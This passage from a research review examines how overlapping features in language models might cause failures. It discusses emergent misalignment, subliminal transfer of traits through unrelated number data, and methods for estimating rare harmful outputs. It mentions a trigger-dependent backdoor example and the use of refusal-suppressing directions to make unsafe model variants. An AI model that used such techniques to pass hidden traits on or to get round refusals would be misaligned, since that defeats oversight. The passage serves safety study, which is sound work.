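The closeness that Minegishi and colleagues measured is therefore more likely to reflect shared meaning than accidental interference. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result from the training text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found features in four open models that could induce or reverse misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Overlap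 could still help the persona to spread, but nobody has shown that emergent misalignment would weaken if the features were further apart.

### Subliminal learning and entangled tokens

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

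Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, trace this to the output layer, which has fewer dimensions than tokens. Because the tokens' directions overlap, raising the score of one token also raises the scores of others, which they call *entangled* tokens. They propose three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the teacher's score for "owl".
2. This also raises the score of an entangled number such as "087", which then appears slightly more often in the teacher's lists.
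3. The student learns to give "087" a higher score, which raises its score for "owl".

To find entangled pairs, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number that scored highest. Conversely, telling the model to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in the matching teacher's lists than in those from other teachers.

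None of these tests measures the overlap between the output directions of "owl" and "087". The numbers came from the model's scores, which depend on every layer, and a number in the prompt can also affect the answer through every layer. *Was it owl a dream*, a check by another researcher, found that an animal's score in Llama 3.2 1B rose steadily through the layers when the model was prompted to love that animal, while the scores of its supposedly entangled numbers barely moved relative to a neutral prompt. For a given animal, most numbers also shifted by similar amounts, so picking those with the largest shift may have selected mostly noise. The researcher did this work in one night and calls it inconclusive.

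Zur and colleagues' own filtering test also left much of the effect unexplained. If entangled numbers are rare outputs, removing improbable tokens from the teacher's lists should stop the transfer. In GPT-4.1 nano, removing them only lowered the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher's preference can transfer to a student without entangled tokens. The transfer depends mainly on *divergence tokens*, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, a teacher that loves owls might continue a list with a 4 where one that loves cats would choose a 7. Excluding these tokens from the student's training removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer was enough for the transfer to occur, although the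 proposed entanglement is in the output layer.

The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen assigned to the same sequences with and without a preference for owls. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the difference in a sequence.

Divergence tokens show where the information about the teacher is, but not why learning a few digits changes a student's favourite animal. One explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues' summary of the original work, describes a theorem that a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. The theorem does not require a layer to have fewer dimensions than features or tokens.

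The effect also depends on conditions unrelated to overlap in the output layer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. The rate at rank 32 was only 12.9% when the prompt omitted the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training. The additions did not alter the output layer, so the overlap between "wolf" and every number was the same throughout.

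When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was typically absent when all weights could change freely. Penalties restricting those changes could bring it back. The effect may therefore depend on the limited capacity of the weight update rather than on the number of dimensions in the model.

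### An experiment that changed the overlap

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, used a different version of the task and both measured and changed the overlap. He first trained a teacher, a copy of the open model Pythia-410M, to favour one token, such as "seven". A student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but the training loss left out "seven". The student's probability for "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

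The tokens whose scores rose most tended to have the output directions that overlapped most with that of "seven". Madl removed the part of the "seven" direction shared with its closest neighbours, and the student's probability for "seven" fell below 0.001. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. The edited model could still learn to output "seven" when trained on it directly, and its predictions on ordinary text did not get worse. The same edit worked in a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters.

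The edit also shortened the direction of "seven", which could have lowered its score for another reason. Madl therefore ran a test that left the direction alone and instead excluded other tokens from the training loss:

| Other tokens excluded | Probability of "seven" after excluding its closest neighbours | Probability after excluding random tokens of similar frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
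| 20 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

This is the clearest evidence in these cases that overlap carries a trait from one model to another. But the overlap was between tokens with related meanings, not accidental. The neighbours of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", and those of "owl" included "eagle". When Madl let the teacher's preference reach the student only through the neighbours, the probability still reached 0.44, but nothing transferred through random tokens alone.

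Madl repeated the experiment with number lists and a favourite digit. The student's probability for the digit rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017, and the same edit removed the rise. He does not claim that overlap is the main cause of such transfer. The digit's closest neighbours were mostly other numbers, so the experiment does not show whether an unrelated pair such as "owl" and "087" can affect each other in this way.

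### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning arise when training changes a model. An arithmetic mistake by the open model Llama is closer to a misfire in a model that has already been trained. When asked to compare 9.8 and 9.11, Llama often answered that 9.11 was larger. The research lab Transluce reports on its page about Monitor, a tool for finding the neurons behind an answer, that the active neurons included some tied to Bible verses and others tied to the September 11 attacks. Switching off the verse neurons raised accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points.

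The intervention shows that these neurons contributed to the error, but not that overlapping features did. Transluce changed the activity of neurons, and a neuron can take part in several features. Bible verses are also relevant to the comparison, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. September 11 likewise comes after September 8, so the wrong answer is correct if the numbers are read as verses or dates. The verse neurons may have correctly detected a plausible reading, and later layers may have failed to suppress it.

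A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, describes a similar case. Llama answered zero when asked how many rs are in "berry". The reader used the same tool and found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is a single example, and again the misleading feature has an obvious connection to the text.

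To tell whether accidental overlap or the training text produced the connection from the verse neurons to the final comparison, researchers would have to trace it. A connection learned from the text should reappear when the model is retrained from a different random starting point, while an accidental one should not, just as the unwanted connections in Olah and colleagues' toy networks differed between training runs.

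### What kind of interference, if any

The three questions give different results for each case:

| Case | Overlap measured? | Overlap changed? | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Yes, far above chance | No | Training strengthens a persona that helps to predict the data |
| Love of an animal passed on through numbers | Not directly | No | Divergence tokens and shared starting weights |
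| Preference for a token left out of the loss | Yes, mainly between related tokens | Yes, and the transfer collapsed | Shared meaning may explain the overlap, but not the effect of removing it |
| 9.11 and 9.8 | No | No, only neurons switched off | The model reads the numbers as verses or dates |

Only Madl's experiment changes the overlap to demonstrate spillover in training. Spillover is a possible but unproven cause of emergent misalignment. In both cases, training leaves the damage in the weights, so it can affect responses to ordinary inputs without an unusual combination of features.

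The 9.11 error occurs while a trained model processes an input, but nobody has shown that it is a misfire. Accuracy tests provide better evidence for errors of this kind. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more likely to fail at combining two concepts, such as a fact and a language, when the concepts' directions were close together. They measured the overlap but did not report changing it, and the failures were wrong answers to factual questions, not harmful behaviour.

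No one has traced a safety failure in any of these cases to random interference between unrelated features. This is only weak evidence that such failures do not happen, because researchers could reproduce the reported cases on demand. A failure that depended on a dormant connection or a rare combination of features might occur once and look like any other mistake.

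## Predicting where and how often interference would cause a failure

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in many millions of inputs, so researchers would have to predict which inputs are most likely to cause a misfire and how often misfires would occur. The proofs and the experiments on small networks help identify those inputs. Statistical methods for rare events help estimate the frequency, whether or not a model uses superposition.

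### Conditions that use up the interference budget

A hypothetical model refuses a request whenever its readout for dangerous requests exceeds 0.5. A false alarm makes the model refuse an innocent request, and a miss makes it answer a dangerous one. As in the earlier example, the layer has 4,000 dimensions, the feature directions are random, and 20 other features are active. The table shows how five conditions change the chance of each error, calculated from the normal distribution.

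| Condition | Example | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 other active features | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| Many active features | 100 other active features | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Unfamiliar combination | Five more features, each shifting the readout by 0.06 in the same direction | 1 in 430 if they raise it | 1 in 430 if they lower it |
| Weak representation | The feature direction has length 0.8 instead of 1 | Practically never | 1 in 150 |
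| Small margin | The request is dangerous to degree 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 | 1 in 13 at 0.4 | 1 in 13 at 0.6 |
| Long chain without correction | Equal, independent errors from ten layers add up | 1 in 80 | 1 in 80 |

A long request that mixes several topics may activate far more features than a typical one. Even if such inputs are rare, they can cause most of the failures. If one input in 1,000 has 100 other active features and the rest have 20, the overall misfire rate is about one in 1.3 million, and nearly all the misfires come from the inputs with 100. The average number of active features is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate.

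Training fits a model's thresholds to the feature combinations in its training data, so unfamiliar combinations can cause errors. Features for chemistry, household products, step-by-step instructions, urgency and secrecy might each overlap slightly with the dangerous-request direction. If two or three of them usually occur together, training can set the threshold to allow for their combined effect, but all five together could cause a false alarm. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, related features supported one another's readouts, so a dangerous request without the usual accompanying features would lose that support and could be missed.

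Guo and colleagues found that small networks represent rare features last and give them less room. In the table, a direction of length 0.8 reduces the readout of a present feature to 0.8², or 0.64. Misses become much more likely because this is only 0.14 above the threshold of 0.5, while false alarms become less likely because interference falls by a fifth. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would bring both error rates to about one in 130 million, but training is unlikely to make that change if the feature hardly affects the average loss. Safety training includes many dangerous requests, so this probably matters most for unusual kinds of danger.

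Errors are most likely on requests near the threshold, but these errors are often the least serious. A question about how to store old pesticides might score 0.4, and reasonable people could disagree about the right response. Errors are more worrying when one of the other conditions has moved a clearly dangerous request close to the threshold.

The figure for long chains assumes that layers neither amplify nor remove errors. The hand-built network of rotating circuits amplified its errors until it collapsed, while perturbation tests suggest that language models remove at least part of a disturbance. The true effect could therefore be much larger or smaller than the figure.

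Because all these conditions use the same interference budget, several mild ones can be worse than a single severe one. Suppose 40 other features are active, the direction has length 0.9, and an unfamiliar combination lowers the readout by 0.1. Alone, these changes would cause a miss about once in 3.5 million, 1.8 million and 130 million dangerous requests, respectively, but together they would cause one about once in 100.

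The list follows from idealised calculations and toy networks, and nobody has tested whether it predicts failures in a language model. Some of the conditions would also cause errors without interference. For example, borderline requests are easy to misclassify, and long requests create more opportunities for error.

### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random testing, which they call *low probability estimation*. They were mainly concerned that a failure that is rare in testing can become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Adversarial training can only correct failures on inputs that someone has found. The Alignment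 Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that do not need a specific input that causes a failure.

Each task in the 2024 experiments consisted of a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs and one target token. The goal was to estimate the probability that the model would rank the target first on an input drawn from that distribution. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton built the inputs from independently drawn tokens, which let them run about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to establish the true values.

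One of the two approaches compared, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger for that output, and a researcher draws inputs so that one in ten does. Inputs with the trigger are now 100,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so each is weighted by 1/100,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and a few hundred inputs are enough to obtain it. One version of importance sampling used the gradient to find tokens that raised the target output's score and drew them more often. The other moved through the space of inputs at random, favouring changes that raised the score.

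*Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs, then uses it to calculate the probability that the target would get the highest score. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A better version, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each recorded activation into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It then combines each of the target parts with each of the remainders, so 1,000 recorded activations give a million artificial ones.

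Importance sampling did best. Its gradient version was better on the one-layer model, and its random search version was better on the two larger models. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the normal fit was barely better than always guessing the same value. The normal fit's poor result is a reason for caution about predictions from geometry, because calculations like those in the table above also assume a normal tail.

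### Heavy tails and the cost of an underestimate

The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Importance sampling sometimes found no input that produced the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. Because the score is infinite for an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know outside an experiment.

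Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty. With α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times that for the high one, which may suit a safety audit. The score is *proper*, meaning that an estimator gets the best average score by reporting its actual estimate.

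They also developed a staged sampling method that works on activations instead of text. It measures each activation by its margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target has the top score once the margin reaches zero.

1. Fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a population from it.
2. Choose a margin that only some of the population exceed. Record that fraction and discard the rest.
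3. Copy the survivors, then move the copies at random without letting any fall below the chosen margin. The moves favour activations that are typical of the fitted distribution.
4. Repeat with higher margins until the population reaches zero, and multiply the recorded fractions.

If one tenth of the population survives each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁷, even though the chance of surviving any one stage is one in ten.

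The activations had *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that its two parts are independent, but extreme values can occur in both together, so it overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's staged method uses a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In their tuning tests, versions with a normal distribution typically had about five times the loss.

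Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on the same three models and the same range of probabilities. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it mostly overestimated. All the methods still had large errors, with standard deviations across target tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of four to more than 1,000. For the rarest targets, even the reference values are uncertain, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

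If interference in single readouts also had heavy tails, misfires could be far more common. Under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the misfire rate calculated earlier would rise from one in a trillion to about one in 7,600. Parulekar and Liu measured the tails of activations, not of interference, and a sum of many small unrelated overlaps should be closer to normal. But nobody has measured a language model's interference distribution as far out as seven standard deviations.

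### Rare harmful answers to a fixed request

Language models usually sample each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an answer is harmful, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

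To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a refusal-suppressing direction to its activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

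Small changes to the wording of a request had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 under the worst of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the risk when people phrase the same request differently.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers and pauses them at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. It then continues about the same number from each group, adjusting their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. For example, if two of 1,000 unfinished answers form a group, each has a weight of 0.001. The method might continue 100 copies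 from that group, each with a weight of 0.00002, so the group's total remains 0.002.

A classifier that scores text for harm is little help in sorting the first few words, which usually look harmless, so the method groups early text by the model's own activations and switches to the classifier later. In a test with TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, toxic stories had a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Three versions that used activations gave average estimates within 5% of this value, while using the classifier throughout gave an error of about 50%. The reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its uncertainty is nearly 30%, and differences of a few percentage points between methods mean little.

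The failures tested on Llama 3.1 8B were more common. Each method used 1,024 answers per run, and the errors below are for the average of five runs. The last column gives the standard error of ordinary sampling with the same total number of answers, calculated from the reference probability.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Error with activations | Error with Angell and colleagues' method | Ordinary sampling (calculated) |
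|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 129% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues' method was more accurate than the rival method in all three cases, but ordinary sampling should do about as well or better at these probabilities. The main reason to use the new method would be for rarer events, where the gain was modest. On the toxic story, the best reported version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that generate examples of rare behaviour, also suggests that progress has been limited. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of fine-tuning the model on examples collected by ordinary sampling.

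These probabilities do not measure misfires directly. A model might recognise a dangerous request, assign refusal a probability of 99.99%, and still comply once in 10,000 attempts because its tokens are sampled at random. Wu and Hilton's set-up comes closer to measuring misfires, because the model always picks its highest-scoring token and only the input varies.

### Forecasting from small samples

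A company that tests a model on 1,000 requests may want to know the risk of misbehavior over a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each test request, the probability that it would make the model misbehave, even if the model never did so in testing. They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests.

Let Q(n) be the probability of misbehaviour that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The method therefore forecasts that one request in 10,000 has a probability above 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and that one in 100,000 has a probability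 above about 1.7%. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect this form for many distributions but does not guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The requests sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the sampled requests. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

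Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other harmful answer. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

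Angell and colleagues' faster estimates could replace the fixed sentence. Angell's team split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and estimates from 30% of them accurately predicted the worst-case risk among the rest. But the two groups contained different rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the test does not show that the forecasts work for new subjects.

Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. If users adapt their requests or apply the model to a new kind of work, the fitted trend may no longer hold.

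### Prediction from geometry and from sampling

Researchers can use the geometry of features to predict a failure by identifying its cause, such as five particular features that overlap with the dangerous-request direction. They could then look for inputs that combine those features, even if nobody has written one. Researchers can already use this kind of reasoning to predict which attacks will succeed on toy classifiers.

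Making the same prediction for a language model would require knowing the true features, their directions, how strongly and how often they occur together, and the decision threshold. Errors in these quantities can change the predicted misfire rate by a factor of hundreds, as the earlier calculation for Gemma 2 2B showed.

Sampling methods need only a model, a source of inputs and a way to recognise the failure. But the resulting estimate applies only to inputs from that source. An estimate from ordinary conversations may be wrong for an agent that reads thousands of pages of code, where many more features could be active at once. Sampling also does not reveal the cause of a failure. If a model misses one dangerous request in a million, sampling cannot show whether features interfered or the model never learned to recognise that kind of danger.

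Nobody has yet joined the two approaches for interference in a trained language model. Parulekar and Liu's method and the weighted ensemble both use activations only to guide sampling, and neither identifies the features involved. The closest work is the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which calculates rare-event probabilities from a network's weights without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the means of the inputs, the correlations between them and some measures of how far their distribution departs from normal. It then calculates how each layer changes these quantities.

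They tested the new method on networks with 256 neurons per layer, four hidden layers and random weights, estimating how often a neuron would exceed a fixed threshold. With the same computation, ordinary sampling could process 5,695 inputs, so it would usually miss any event much rarer than one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

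These networks were untrained and received normally distributed inputs, so they had no learned features or unusual combinations of them. Wu and colleagues expect that a trained network would require separating the structure that training created from the part that still looks random. The center had earlier tried a model closer to superposition in *Analytically Learning VAEs* (2024), where each layer's activations are a sum of independent features plus normally distributed noise. The paper describes the construction's applicability as "fairly narrow". The independence assumption also excludes features that occur together unusually often, which is one of the conditions most likely to use up an interference budget.

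Importance sampling combines geometry with sampling more directly. Researchers could use estimated feature directions to generate inputs that meet several of the risk conditions, then weight the results by how common such inputs are in ordinary use. If the estimated directions were wrong, the method would need more samples, but the weighted result would still be correct on average, as long as the generated inputs could include every kind of input that causes a failure.
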